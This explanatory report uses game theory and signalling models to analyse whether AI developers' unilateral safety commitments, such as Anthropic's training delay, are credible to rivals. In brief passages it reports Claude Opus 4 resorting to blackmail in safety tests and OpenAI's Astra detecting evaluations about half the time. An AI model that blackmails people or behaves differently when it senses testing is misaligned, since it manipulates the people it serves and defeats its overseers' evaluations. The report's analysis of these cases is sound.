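# Unilateral public commitments in technology races: whether rivals believe them, and who pays for them

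## What is a unilateral public commitment, and why would a competitor make one?

A unilateral public commitment is a public statement or act by which one competitor gives up a practice that would help it in a race, without waiting for its rivals to agree. The standard case in artificial intelligence is a developer that announces it will test its models for safety before releasing them, even though its rivals may not. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a related promise. He said that a team of outside safety assessors, or "embedded evaluators", would get ongoing access to the company, similar to an employee's, to verify that it keeps to its safety practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing to this step now", and he called on governments to make the other leading companies match it.

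In this report, a "refusal" is a unilateral public commitment, and the "first mover" is the competitor that makes it. Economists use "first-mover advantage" in a different sense, to mean the gains from reaching a market first, which a refusal usually puts at risk. A company "holds back" when it accepts a delay or a lost sale to keep to a safety practice.

A company can make a unilateral commitment alone, whereas an agreement takes effect only when several parties consent. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, relayed a CNN report that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry standards body to test advanced models before deployment. No company can create such a body alone. A commitment can also be voluntary without being unilateral. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021)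 models a race in which developers may enter safety commitments in pairs, and finds that this option does a lot to promote safe conduct, but each commitment needs a partner. A law binds every competitor within its reach without their consent, and a state enforces it. A private policy may restrain a company as firmly as a public one, but rivals cannot respond to a policy they don't know about.

### Promises, acts and conditions

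A refusal can be a promise about the future or an act already done. The evaluator pledge was a promise when Amodei made it. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, instead pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse AI agent earlier in the year to strengthen its security, and added: "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would" (Thomas, 2026, *Zuckerberg rejects calls for co-ordinated slowdown in AI development*). Many cases mix the two. In late November, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had put off the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, so part of the delay had already happened and part was still a promise (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

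Unlike a promise, which a company can break, a delay that has already happened can't be taken back. But a past delay covers only one product, and outsiders may not know what caused it. One commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished training one set of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of the work anyway.

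Some statements about safety are not commitments of either kind. The Straits Times' *Amazon enters AI safety fray, calls for "rigorous testing," safeguards* reports that an Amazon spokesperson told Reuters that developers should release models only when they are ready and safe. Amazon did not say whether it would take the measures its competitors had just announced. It gave up nothing specific, so a rival would have no promise to believe or doubt.

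Commitments can also be unconditional or conditional. An unconditional commitment holds whatever anyone else does, while a conditional one holds only as long as rivals hold back too, or until the company meets a stated test. Anthropic's delay depends on a test of its own progress, not on what OpenAI or Google does. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*, the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its safety and security progress by January.

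In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) regard unconditional unilateral commitments as probably the easiest to make, because a competitor needs only a way to shape its own options, most commonly by taking a step that is hard to reverse. Conditional commitments are harder to make because the competitor must bind itself to a more complicated pattern of behaviour, but they can achieve more, and a set of them can even form an agreement. Their example is the compact under which US states each pledge their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote, on condition that enough other states do the same.

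### Two developers, test or skip

How much more a conditional commitment can do depends on what each side gains by cutting corners, as a small numerical example illustrates. Two developers are about to release competing products, and each can test its product fully or skip the tests. Testing takes money and time, and a delay is a serious disadvantage if the first product out captures the market. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives several reasons why the first product might do so: the leader can patent its work, lock in users who find it a nuisance to switch, and hire scarce talent early. Each cell in the table gives developer A's payoff first and developer B's second, in arbitrary units.

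| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | 6, 6 | 2, 8 |
| A skips | 8, 2 | 3, 3 |

If B tests, A gets 6 by testing and 8 by skipping. If B skips, A gets 2 by testing and 3 by skipping. So A does better to skip whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both skip and get 3 each, although both would prefer the 6 each they would get if both tested. A game with this structure is called a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual skipping is its only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither side can gain by changing its own choice alone.

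Now change one number. Suppose a developer that skips while its rival tests gets 5 instead of 8.

| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | 6, 6 | 2, 5 |
| A skips | 5, 2 | 3, 3 |

A still does better to skip if B skips (3 against 2), but now does better to test if B tests (6 against 5). This gives two equilibria, one where both test and one where both skip, and which one the developers reach depends on what each expects the other to do. This is an assurance game, which much of the literature calls a stag hunt. If A thinks B will test with probability p, testing is worth 6p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 4p to A and skipping is worth 5p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + 2p, so A does better to test when p is above one half.

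*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda, calls the two temptations to cut corners "greed" and "fear". Greed is what a player gains by cutting corners when the other side cooperates, and fear is the loss it avoids by cutting corners when the other side does so too. In the first table, greed is 8 − 6 = 2 and fear is 3 − 2 = 1. In the second, greed is 5 − 6 = −1 and fear is still 1. Changing the 8 to a 5 removes the greed but leaves the fear, which a believable refusal to cut corners can reduce.

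Commitments work differently in the two games. Suppose A commits unconditionally to testing and B believes it completely. In the prisoner's dilemma, B gets 6 from testing and 8 from skipping, so B skips and A is left with 2. In the assurance game, B gets 6 from testing and 5 from skipping, so B tests. If A instead commits to test only if B tests, B's choice in the prisoner's dilemma is between both testing (6) and both skipping (3), so B tests. Dafoe and colleagues make the general point that a conditional commitment is enough to overcome the prisoner's dilemma and an unconditional one is not. But A must see what B did in time to react, which is hard when the testing happens inside another company.

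A smaller prize for being first could turn an 8 into a 5, as could liability for harm or customers who avoid untested products. Askell and colleagues concede that the prize may be small or absent in AI, since later entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. In effect, Zuckerberg claimed in September 2026 that the number is already low. According to Thomas, he argued that labs face "significant" liability if their models cause harm, and that any lab that neglects alignment (making models behave as people intend) will fall behind.

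Askell and colleagues list five factors that make cooperation between AI developers more likely. Four correspond to entries in the table: large shared gains from cooperating (the 6), small losses for a company that cooperates when others don't (the 2), small gains from exploiting a cooperator (the 8), and large shared losses if everyone cuts corners (the 3). The fifth is trust, which is p in the calculation above.

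Researchers disagree about which game the AI race resembles. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model two countries that choose between a baseline and an accelerated path to AI able to replace human thinking on most tasks. The countries tend to accelerate when the gains from arriving first exceed the perceived risks of hurrying. When the perceived risks are larger, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, rejects the usual label. In its nuclear example, building the weapons can be a prisoner's dilemma while using them is, under a few assumptions, a stag hunt, so the same two rivals play different games depending on the decision they face.

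A single round of test-or-skip also leaves out time. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), two companies race over at least five rounds, nine on average. A safe step moves a company forward by 1.0 and an unsafe step by 1.5, and the unsafe step pays better in every round. Only at the end may a company that has taken many unsafe steps lose everything it has earned. A developer in that position could appear to be winning for years, so it is hard for anyone, including the developer, to know whether the true payoff is an 8 or a 5.

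### Who hears a refusal

The payoffs so far cover only the two developers, but other people also hear a public refusal, and the first mover may want something different from each audience.

A competitor that makes a commitment wants its rivals to show restraint in return. It also wants more sales or higher prices from customers. Askell and colleagues note that buyers who prefer safe products will pay more for them, provided they can tell which products are safe. The competitor also wants to attract job applicants, who can tell other companies about the commitment. Amodei writes in his second essay that when candidates say they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this approach but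 worries that candidates may cite the practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead the other companies about how much the practice matters to recruiting.

Investors' reactions are harder to predict, because they might see a refusal as lost revenue or as a sign of good management. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, eleven days after the company's stock market debut. One day's trading is weak evidence, and the essay in which he announced the delay covered much else that may have affected the price.

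A first mover may want regulators to treat it more lightly, or to make rivals do what it already does, which would remove its disadvantage. This motive attracts suspicion. Global News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) raises the question of what the companies have to gain from warning about their own products, and describes them as seeking to shape how AI is controlled. Thomas quotes Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, as saying that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulations.

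So a company can benefit from a refusal even if no rival believes it. If customers, recruits, investors and regulators together add more than 1 to the lone tester's payoff of 2, a company does better by testing than by skipping, even against a rival that skips. Companies may also have motives other than profit. Askell and colleagues treat them as purely profit-seeking only as a worst case, and expect the people who run and staff them to care about preventing harm for its own sake.

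A statement that persuades customers need not persuade rivals, partly because they want to know different things. A customer wants to know whether the product is safe enough to buy, and usually can't check, while a rival wants to know whether the first mover will still be testing next year, when it has fallen behind and testing would lose it the market. The rival runs similar tests itself and knows how easily a company can trim them. It also has more to lose from a mistake, because if it tests after believing a false refusal, it gets the payoff of 2. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, adds that an ethical commitment can be an honest report of what the people making it intend and still be useless for predicting what their company will do.

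Most announcements are cheap talk, meaning that a false one is as easy to make as a true one. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) models a speaker who knows which of two situations holds and addresses two listeners, each of whom then acts on what she believes. In private, a listener can trust the speaker only if he would want her to know the truth in either situation. In public, his honesty depends on his combined gain or loss across both listeners. In the paper's example, a firm always wants to scare off a potential competitor but has reason to be honest with the capital market. If the capital market matters more to the firm, its public statements are honest and the competitor learns something from them. If the competitor matters more, neither the competitor nor the investors learn anything. In laboratory experiments, *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences* (Battaglini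 and Makarov) found clear evidence that adding a second audience changes communication between the speaker and the first.

The theory gives little reason to believe a refusal. A careless company would like customers, recruits and regulators to think it careful, and rivals too if that slows them down. Each of these audiences gives it a reason to lie, so a larger audience makes the false claim more attractive. Investors are the most likely exception, because a shareholder who believes the refusal should expect lost sales, and a company that secretly plans to race would not want that. If investors respond to a refusal by buying the shares, this deterrent disappears, and rivals need some other reason to believe the refusal, such as a costly signal (an act that would hurt a careless company more than a careful one).

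Any refusal therefore raises three questions. The first is whether rivals believe the first mover will keep testing once testing puts it at a disadvantage. The second is how they respond. If both test, each gets 6, so even a fully convinced rival has a reason to skip testing if its payoff from skipping is 8, and a reason to test if that payoff is 5. The third is who loses when the rival skips. The first mover gets 2 instead of 6, while the rival gets 8 instead of 6. The table leaves out the people whom an untested product might harm.

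## When should a rival believe the refusal?

A refusal that is only cheap talk tells a rival something only if some developers would not want to make it.

A bare promise to test does not meet this condition, as the two test-or-skip games show. Suppose developer A is either careful, with the payoffs of the assurance game, or careless, with those of the prisoner's dilemma, and B cannot tell which. If B tests, the careful A gets 6 instead of 3 and the careless A gets 8 instead of 3. Both types want B to test, so both will promise to test, and B learns nothing from the promise.

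Words can carry information in other settings. Trager (2024), in *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy*, cites economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's standard result that cheap talk can be more precise when the speaker's and listener's interests are closer. Two developers share some interests, since an accident at one could cause trouble for both. But a careless A gains 5 from fooling B into testing, and B loses 1 by being fooled (it gets 2 instead of 3), so their interests conflict on this question.

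### When a refusal carries information

A refusal is informative if it hurts a careless company more than a careful one. The economist Michael Spence worked out this logic for job applicants in 1973. If able people find it easier to get a degree, employers can infer ability from the degree, even if the applicants learned nothing useful while getting it.

Let R be what the first mover gains from being trusted. A careful company refuses to skip tests if R is greater than its cost of refusing, and a careless company doesn't refuse if R is less than its own cost. So the refusal distinguishes careful companies from careless ones only when R lies between the two costs.

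Suppose refusing costs a careful company 100 and a careless one 300. The careless company might spend more because its product needs more repairs to pass a serious test. The careful company also values a safer product for its own sake, which offsets part of what it spends.

| Value of being trusted | Careful company's net gain from refusing | Careless company's net gain from refusing | What a refusal tells a rival |
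|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −50 | −250 | Neither type refuses |
| 200 | 100 | −100 | The company is careful |
| 400 | 300 | 100 | Nothing, because both types refuse |

A high cost makes a refusal credible only if it is higher for one type than the other. If refusing cost both types 150, both would do it for a reward of 200. Even when the costs differ, a large enough reward will lead both types to refuse. This is a problem for a company that is good at marketing its caution. If customers and recruits come to value a reputation for safety more, R rises from 200 towards 400, and rivals can no longer learn anything from the refusal. Rosenstock lists this among the open problems for signals of good intent in AI: their meaning can shift over time as perverse incentives act on the people who send them.

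Even when some careless developers imitate careful ones, a refusal can still be evidence that a developer is careful, though far from proof. Suppose half of all developers are careful, and all of them refuse. A careless developer loses 300 by refusing, and being trusted is worth 400 if rivals are certain the developer is careful and proportionally less if they have doubts. If every careless developer refused too, rivals would be only 50% sure, and trust would be worth 200, which is less than the 300 lost. So only some careless developers imitate. They stop when rivals are 75% sure, because trust is then worth exactly 300. This happens when one in three careless developers refuses. Seeing a refusal then raises a rival's confidence that the developer is careful from 50% to 75%.

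The rival should care whether the company is careful or careless, even though a careless company that imitates a careful one still pays 300 to run the tests. The careless company will stop testing as soon as trust is worth less than 300, for example once the rival has already accepted a slower schedule, while the careful company will continue until trust is worth less than 100.

### Four ways to pay

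Spence's model doesn't cover how a company should arrange the cost. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, compared two ways a national leader can do it. The leader can tie hands, by creating a penalty they will face later if they don't follow through. The usual penalty is an "audience cost", such as voters' anger at a broken promise. Or the leader can sink costs, by spending money up front on something like mobilising troops. In the equilibria of Fearon's games, leaders never bluff with either signal.

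Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, describes tying hands as a form of commitment and sinking costs as a form of signalling. Tying hands exposes a company to a penalty if it breaks its promise, which changes what it will want to do next year. Money already spent does not change that, so it makes the refusal more believable only if the rival thinks a careless company would not have spent it.

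Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that Fearon's two mechanisms differ in when the sender bears the cost and in whether the cost depends on the sender keeping its word. These two properties make four combinations, and the literature had discussed only two of them. Quek called the other two installment costs and reducible costs.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, then applied all four to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), which appears to be the first full attempt to do this for AI companies as well as governments. The examples below follow its suggestions, with some adaptation to fit a company that refuses to skip tests.

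| Mechanism | Who pays | When | Example at an AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only a company that breaks its word | Later | A public promise to test every model, which customers and staff would punish it for breaking |
| Sunk costs | Every company that sends the signal | At once | Building a large testing facility |
| Installment costs | Every company that sends the signal | Later, in one payment or a stream | Paying for outside checks on its models year after year |
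| Reducible costs | Every company that sends the signal, though one that keeps its word gets some or all of it back | At once, with the recovery later | Research that makes its models easier to inspect, which saves money only if it goes on to inspect them |

Most real signals mix these. Quek's example is an American nuclear base in an allied country. The United States sinks the cost of building the base and pays to maintain it in installments, but it has not sunk anything yet on the day it announces the base. Anthropic's postponed training run also mixed the two. The weeks already lost when Amodei announced the delay were sunk, and the weeks still to come were installments, which the company could have cut short. Quek points out that a sender who can stop paying installments may also need to tie its hands so that others believe it will keep paying.

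CSET's three case studies cover military AI, the American government's promotion of "democratic AI" that respects rights and privacy, and how companies signalled when they released large language models. In the last of these it treats Anthropic's delayed release of its first Claude chatbot as an installment cost, paid in lost future revenue. (Amodei has since said that the choice lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI, according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*.)

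The brief acknowledges several limits. Companies may think about costs differently from governments, or from companies in other countries, so a sacrifice that looks large to officials in Washington may look like ordinary business to a rival's board. Some signals are unintentional, and several sent at once may contradict each other. The openness that makes a signal believable can also conflict with privacy and security, because a company that shows rivals exactly how it tests its model may reveal how the model works.

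CSET's definition of costly signals also doesn't fully fit its list of them. It defines them as statements or actions for which the sender loses something if it backs down. That describes tying hands well, but a company that has built a testing facility has spent the money whether or not it backs down. This difference matters a great deal for promises of restraint.

### Do people believe the more expensive signal?

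Quek tested all four mechanisms on 1,707 American adults, recruited online in December 2017. Every participant read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Quek randomly assigned each person one mechanism and a cost of 0, 2 or 10, on a scale from 0 ("costless") to 10 ("extremely costly"). In the reducible version, for instance, X had already incurred the cost and would get it all back if it carried out the threat. Participants then rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

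| Average credibility score | Cost 0 | Cost 2 | Cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment costs | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible costs | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

For sunk costs and tying hands, a high cost made the threat more credible than no cost did, but a low cost made no significant difference. For installment costs, even a high cost did not make the threat significantly more credible, perhaps because people discount future payments. Only reducible costs increased credibility at both levels. Quek suggests that people find it natural for X to follow through if that is how it gets its money back.

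The low scores at a cost of 2 fit Fearon's conjecture that a half-hearted signal can suggest the sender was unwilling to pay for a full one. If the same holds for companies, a token refusal may do no more for a company's credibility than a bare statement. But 54% of the people who read about a threat with no sunk cost still found it credible, so listeners gave cheap talk more weight than the theory allows.

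Scores are safer to compare along a row than down a column. Even when all four threats cost nothing, their scores ran from 3.11 to 4.45, so the wording of each scenario must have had its own effect. Participants also had nothing at stake. In earlier experiments where players earned money, Quek found that senders with high resolve were more likely to sink costs, but receivers gave way equally often with or without the signal. All of these experiments tested threats, so no participant had to decide whether to trust a promise to hold back.

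### Why restraint is harder to signal than resolve

Scholars of international relations call the problem of showing good intentions "reassurance". Andrew Kydd's 2000 model is a standard starting point. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder, 2026) describes models of this kind, in which each state is unsure whether the other has the preferences of an assurance game or of a prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation on a smaller matter can then build trust for a larger one. Yoder quotes Kydd's example of two states that first sign a trade treaty and later a security treaty.

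Suppose, for example, that two developers face the test-or-skip payoffs and each thinks there is a 40% chance that the other is careful. In a single round, a careful developer tests only if that chance is above 50%, so both skip. Now suppose they release two products, one after the other. Careful developers test the first product and careless ones don't. A careful developer then tests the second only if both tested the first.

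This works only if the first product is small enough that a careful developer will risk testing it alone, but large enough that a careless developer won't test it just to fool its rival. Suppose the first product makes up 70% of the business and there is a 40% chance that the rival is careful. A careless developer that tests the first product gives up 2 if the rival is careful (8 − 6) and 1 if not (3 − 2), for an average loss of 1.4, or 0.98 after scaling by 70%. In return, it has a 40% chance of gaining 5 (8 − 3) by exploiting a careful rival over the second product, for an average gain of 2, or 0.60 after scaling by 30%. The loss is larger than the gain, so it doesn't test. The same arithmetic gives the other entries.

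| First product's share of the business | Careless developer: cost and gain of pretending | Careful developer: cost and gain of testing first | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.42 and 1.40 | 0.06 and 0.84 | The careless developer pretends |
| 70% | 0.98 and 0.60 | 0.14 and 0.36 | Testing shows who is careful |
| 90% | 1.26 and 0.20 | 0.18 and 0.12 | The careful developer won't risk it |

With these payoffs, the first product has to make up between about 59% and 86% of the business. Within that range, two careful developers who would have skipped testing in a single round both test the second product.

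But the example relies on the two developers moving at the same time. A careless developer loses more by testing than a careful one only because its rival might be testing too, in which case it misses a chance to exploit the rival. If A instead tests alone while B is known to be skipping, which is the usual position of a first mover, both types of A get 2 instead of 3. They lose the same amount, but the careless type has more to gain from B's trust (5 against 3), so it would accept any loss that a careful type would. A lone refusal is therefore informative only if testing hurts the careless company more for some other reason, like the extra repairs in the earlier example.

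Yoder argues that reassurance is systematically harder than coercive bargaining, in which a state wants to show that it will fight, partly because power changes. A weak but rising state has good reason to behave well whatever it intends, because bad behaviour would provoke stronger states to stop its rise. In the early 2000s American observers could learn little from China's cooperation, since a hostile China would have cooperated too. A threat from a rising state does not have this problem, because the state will only become more willing to fight as it grows. The similar worry about a technology company is that it will test while it needs goodwill and stop testing once it is dominant.

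Honest senders also give up more to reassure a rival than to threaten one. A state that means its threat loses nothing by accepting a penalty for backing down, because it never expects to back down, and any weapons it buys will help it in the fight. A state that means its promise of restraint may have to give up weapons it wanted for protection against somebody else. Similarly, a careful developer that delays a release may lose customers to a third company outside the contest. If these losses make honest senders reluctant to send strong signals, dishonest senders only have to copy weak ones.

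Audience costs are a possible exception, since leaders bear them only if they break the promise. Yoder doubts that they work well for reassurance, because a hawkish public is unlikely to punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary. He cites experiments in which audience costs were weaker for assurances than for threats, or absent. Takei, however, concluded from a 2025 survey experiment that audience costs can make assurances credible. An AI company has a different audience. Customers who bought a product because the company tests it might well object if the testing stopped, while shareholders might welcome the change.

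The last obstacle in Yoder's account is that outsiders often can't tell which issue is behind a conciliatory or hostile act. China's claims in the South China Sea could be about natural resources, regional military power, control of trade routes or national identity, and the United States cares far more about some of these than others. A state with hostile aims will attribute its behaviour to whichever issue the other side minds least. A refusal is ambiguous in the same way. If a company withholds a model because the model is good at hacking, a rival learns something about the company's attitude to hacking, but not much about whether the company would give up a lead to finish its other tests. But in bargaining, states have reason to be honest about their priorities, because they want concessions on what they value most.

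Reassurance is still possible, and Yoder does not claim otherwise. One remedy in the literature is for the receiver to keep up limited opposition whatever the sender does, which reduces the reward for lying.

### Fearon's games turned round

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes a scenario that combines most of these difficulties. The United States is about to acquire AI powerful enough to give it a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning that it could get its way over other countries indefinitely. Its adversaries might attack first to prevent this, so the United States wants to convince them that it would never use the advantage to threaten their survival.

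In Fearon's games, a defender tries to show that it will fight if challenged, so tying hands means making it costly to back down. Patell and Guest turn this round. Their State A tries to show that it will hold back, so tying hands means making it costly to press an advantage. The game has three steps:

1. State A learns whether it is restrained or aggressive, and sends a signal of some size.
2. State B, which sees the signal but not the type, either attacks or waits.
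3. If B waited, A gains the decisive advantage and either exploits it or does not.

Suppose, for illustration, that each side loses 10 in a war. Exploiting the advantage is worth 50 to an aggressive A and nothing to a restrained one. B loses 40 if it is exploited, so it would rather fight. If B waits and A holds back, both get zero, apart from anything A loses by sending the signal.

With tied hands, A incurs a penalty if it exploits its advantage. If the penalty is 30, an aggressive A will make the promise, wait, then take the 50 and accept the penalty. If the penalty is 50 or more, it has no reason to break the promise. B can then wait safely without learning which type it faces, because both types will hold back.

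Sunk costs cannot show a rival that A is restrained. An aggressive A would accept a sunk cost of up to 60 to be left in peace, since it would gain 50 and avoid a loss of 10 from war. A restrained A would only avoid the war, so it would accept at most 10. Any sunk cost high enough to deter an aggressive A would therefore also deter a restrained one. The developer that tests alone has the same problem, which is the reverse of Spence's condition that the signal be less costly for the honest sender. Installment costs fail in the same way, because A bears them whatever it does with its advantage.

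Reducible costs work like tied hands. A pays a deposit up front and recovers it by holding back, so a deposit of at least 50 removes the temptation to break the commitment. Patell and Guest think this is among the more promising mechanisms because it does not depend on public anger, though states have little experience of using it for restraint.

In the basic versions of all four games, no signal reveals A's type. That changes only if an aggressive A would rather go to war now than leave its advantage unused, perhaps because it fears that B will catch up. Then a large enough penalty or deposit can reveal A's type, but sunk and installment costs still can't.

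These results assume that A's character never changes. Patell and Guest drop this assumption and let a restrained A turn aggressive before the last step, for example after an election. B should then wait only if the chance of a change is no greater than the loss from war divided by the loss from being exploited. With the numbers above, that limit is 10/40, or 25%. A company can change its chief executive or come under pressure from new shareholders, so a rival has to estimate the same risk.

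The games also assume that A will gain an overwhelming advantage. Patell and Guest regard this as the hardest case and expect restraint to be more feasible when adversaries are unsure whether the advantage is possible, or whether the United States would want to use it. They think any single measure would probably be inadequate and suggest combining several.

Their paper is about states, and the analogy with companies is imperfect. A developer that distrusts its rival would normally respond by racing, which is much less drastic than war. The prize is usually smaller too, because a temporary market lead is worth less than permanent dominance over other countries. It is therefore easier to imagine a penalty large enough to deter a company from breaking its promise. That would change if the companies believed that the first to build a sufficiently powerful system would win nearly everything.

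### Other explanations for a refusal

In all these models, the rival knows how much the other side gives up by refusing. In practice the rival has to guess, and there are several reasons to refuse that have little to do with caution.

The first mover might simply be behind. A company whose model won't be ready until January gives up nothing by promising not to release it before then. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 40% chance that the company is careful, and that a careful company would delay nine times out of ten. If a careless company would delay only one time in ten, seeing a delay raises the rival's estimate from 40% to 86%. If a careless company would delay eight times out of ten because its product isn't ready, the same delay raises the estimate only to 43%.

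This explanation is less convincing when the company has a finished product. In April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page report on Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as its most capable model yet, but withheld the model from general release because of its hacking abilities. CPPPE's *The Deferral Trap*, from the University of Maryland, describes how the company instead gave access to selected technology partners so that defenders could prepare. It is hard to argue that Anthropic held the model back because it was unfinished, although the company still got some commercial use out of it.

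Critics more often say that Anthropic is selling an image. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports a long-standing accusation that the company practices "doom marketing", advertising its products by calling them dangerous. Days after filing confidentially to go public, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from a slowdown, provided its global peers agreed and somebody could enforce it. In *No, Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI development*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the company's talk of a pause "cost-free" rhetoric, timed for the stock market listing. He seems right that it was cost-free, because a company that would slow down only if everyone else did has given up nothing so far, and a careless company could say the same.

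Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, makes the broader charge that Anthropic has used a "veneer of safety" to market itself while paying too little attention to the harm that existing chatbots can do. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* notes that cynics might ask why the company went on to release another model, Fable, if Mythos was so dangerous. Its author finds Anthropic's actions understandable and thinks the way it justifies them sets the company apart.

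Some of Anthropic's disclosures are harder to explain as advertising. In 2025 it published tests in which its model Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail. Fortune (2025) suggested that the bad publicity might lead other companies to be less open, and noted that OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, on the grounds that it was not a "frontier" model. If fear of a backlash does deter rivals from such disclosures, then disclosing probably hurts a company, and it is better evidence of carefulness than a statement about pauses. A believer in doom marketing would answer that frightening test results are good publicity for a company whose brand is safety. The rival therefore has to judge how much the disclosure hurt Anthropic in particular, rather than how much it would hurt another company.

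A profitable refusal isn't necessarily a false one. RealClearMarkets' *Anthropic's Altruism and Strategic Interest* (2026) raises the question in its subtitle of whether the two are "Aligned Too Neatly". A neat fit is suspicious to someone judging the company's character, but mildly reassuring to a rival trying to predict whether the company will still be testing next year, because a company that makes money from its caution has a reason to continue. That reason could disappear if customers lose interest.

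A first mover might also want regulation that hurts its competitors. In the earlier example, a law requiring everyone to test would cost a careless company 300 but a careful one nothing extra if it was already testing. The company that gains most from such a law is therefore the one that really does test, and a rival can learn little from its lobbying about whether the refusal is sincere. There is some evidence against this motive in Anthropic's case. According to a summary of *What could be more topical on the EAF than the theory of change and ethics of Anthropic PBC?*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the company's leaders have lobbied against strong regulation. If that is right, they were not simply seeking the heaviest possible rules for everyone else, though they might still have wanted weaker rules that suited them. Support for a law that would cost Anthropic more than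 its rivals would be much harder to explain as an attempt to hurt them.

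## Will a rival that believes the refusal hold back too?

In the prisoner's dilemma, a rival that is certain the first mover will test still skips (8 against 6), and this belief slightly strengthens its incentive to skip. If developer B thinks developer A will test with probability p, skipping is worth 8p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + 5p to B, and testing is worth 2 + 4p. The advantage of skipping is therefore 1 + p, which rises from 1 when B is sure that A will skip to 2 when B is sure that A will test.

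In the assurance game, B's threshold of one half comes from the cost of its two possible mistakes. If B skips while A tests, it gets 5 instead of 6. Call this loss g. If B tests while A skips, it gets 2 instead of 3. Call this loss f. Testing is the better bet when pg is greater than (1 − p)f, which rearranges to

p > f / (f + g).

Here both losses, f and g, are 1. If the damage from being the only one to test raised f to 9 while g stayed at 1, B would have to be 90% sure that A would test before it tested too. If g were 9 and f were 1, B would have to be only 10% sure.

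A refusal therefore changes what B does only if it moves p across the threshold. In the earlier example with imitators, seeing a refusal raised a rival's confidence that the developer was careful from 50% to 75%. If B treats that as the chance that A will keep testing, the refusal changes B's decision when the threshold is 60% but not when it is 90%.

### "I test only while you test"

A conditional refusal works even in the prisoner's dilemma, because B gets 6 by holding back and 3 by racing. But this assumes that A finds out what B did in time to respond, and then does respond.

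Testing can be the better choice for B even if A sometimes misreads B's conduct. Suppose A reads it correctly with probability q. If B tests, it gets 6 when A reads it correctly and 2 when A wrongly concludes that B skipped, for an average of 2 + 4q. If B skips, it gets 3 when A catches it and 8 when A is fooled, for an average of 8 − 5q. The first average is higher when q is greater than 2/3, so A has to be right more than two-thirds of the time.

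That may still be a lot to ask. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion piece in The New Indian Express, points out that a data centre training its own successor looks, from outside, exactly like one answering questions about recipes. Even a company's own testers may not learn much. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026), a podcast from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, describes safety tests of OpenAI's model Astra, which detected about half the time that it was being tested. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't say whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. If B did the same, it would meet A's condition if that only required tests, but not if it required B to know that its product was safe.

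How quickly A notices cheating matters because B collects 8 in every round until then. Suppose the race continues after each round with probability d, and A stops testing for good once it catches B. If A needs k rounds to notice, B averages 8 − 5dᵏ per round by cheating and 6 by testing honestly, with each round weighted by the chance of reaching it. B therefore stays honest if dᵏ is at least 0.4.

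| Chance that the race continues after each round | Longest A can take to notice |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 round |
| 70% | 2 rounds |
| 90% | 8 rounds |

In a long race, A can be slow to detect that B has gone ahead and still have time to respond. But if B thinks the next product might decide the race, even quick detection comes too late to deter B.

The last requirement is that A follows through. A careful A has reason to keep both its promise to test if B tests, which gets it 6 rather than 5, and its threat to skip if B skips, which gets it 3 rather than 2. A careless A would also carry out the threat, but it would rather break the promise, because it gets 8 by skipping while B tests. So B has to worry more about the promise than the threat.

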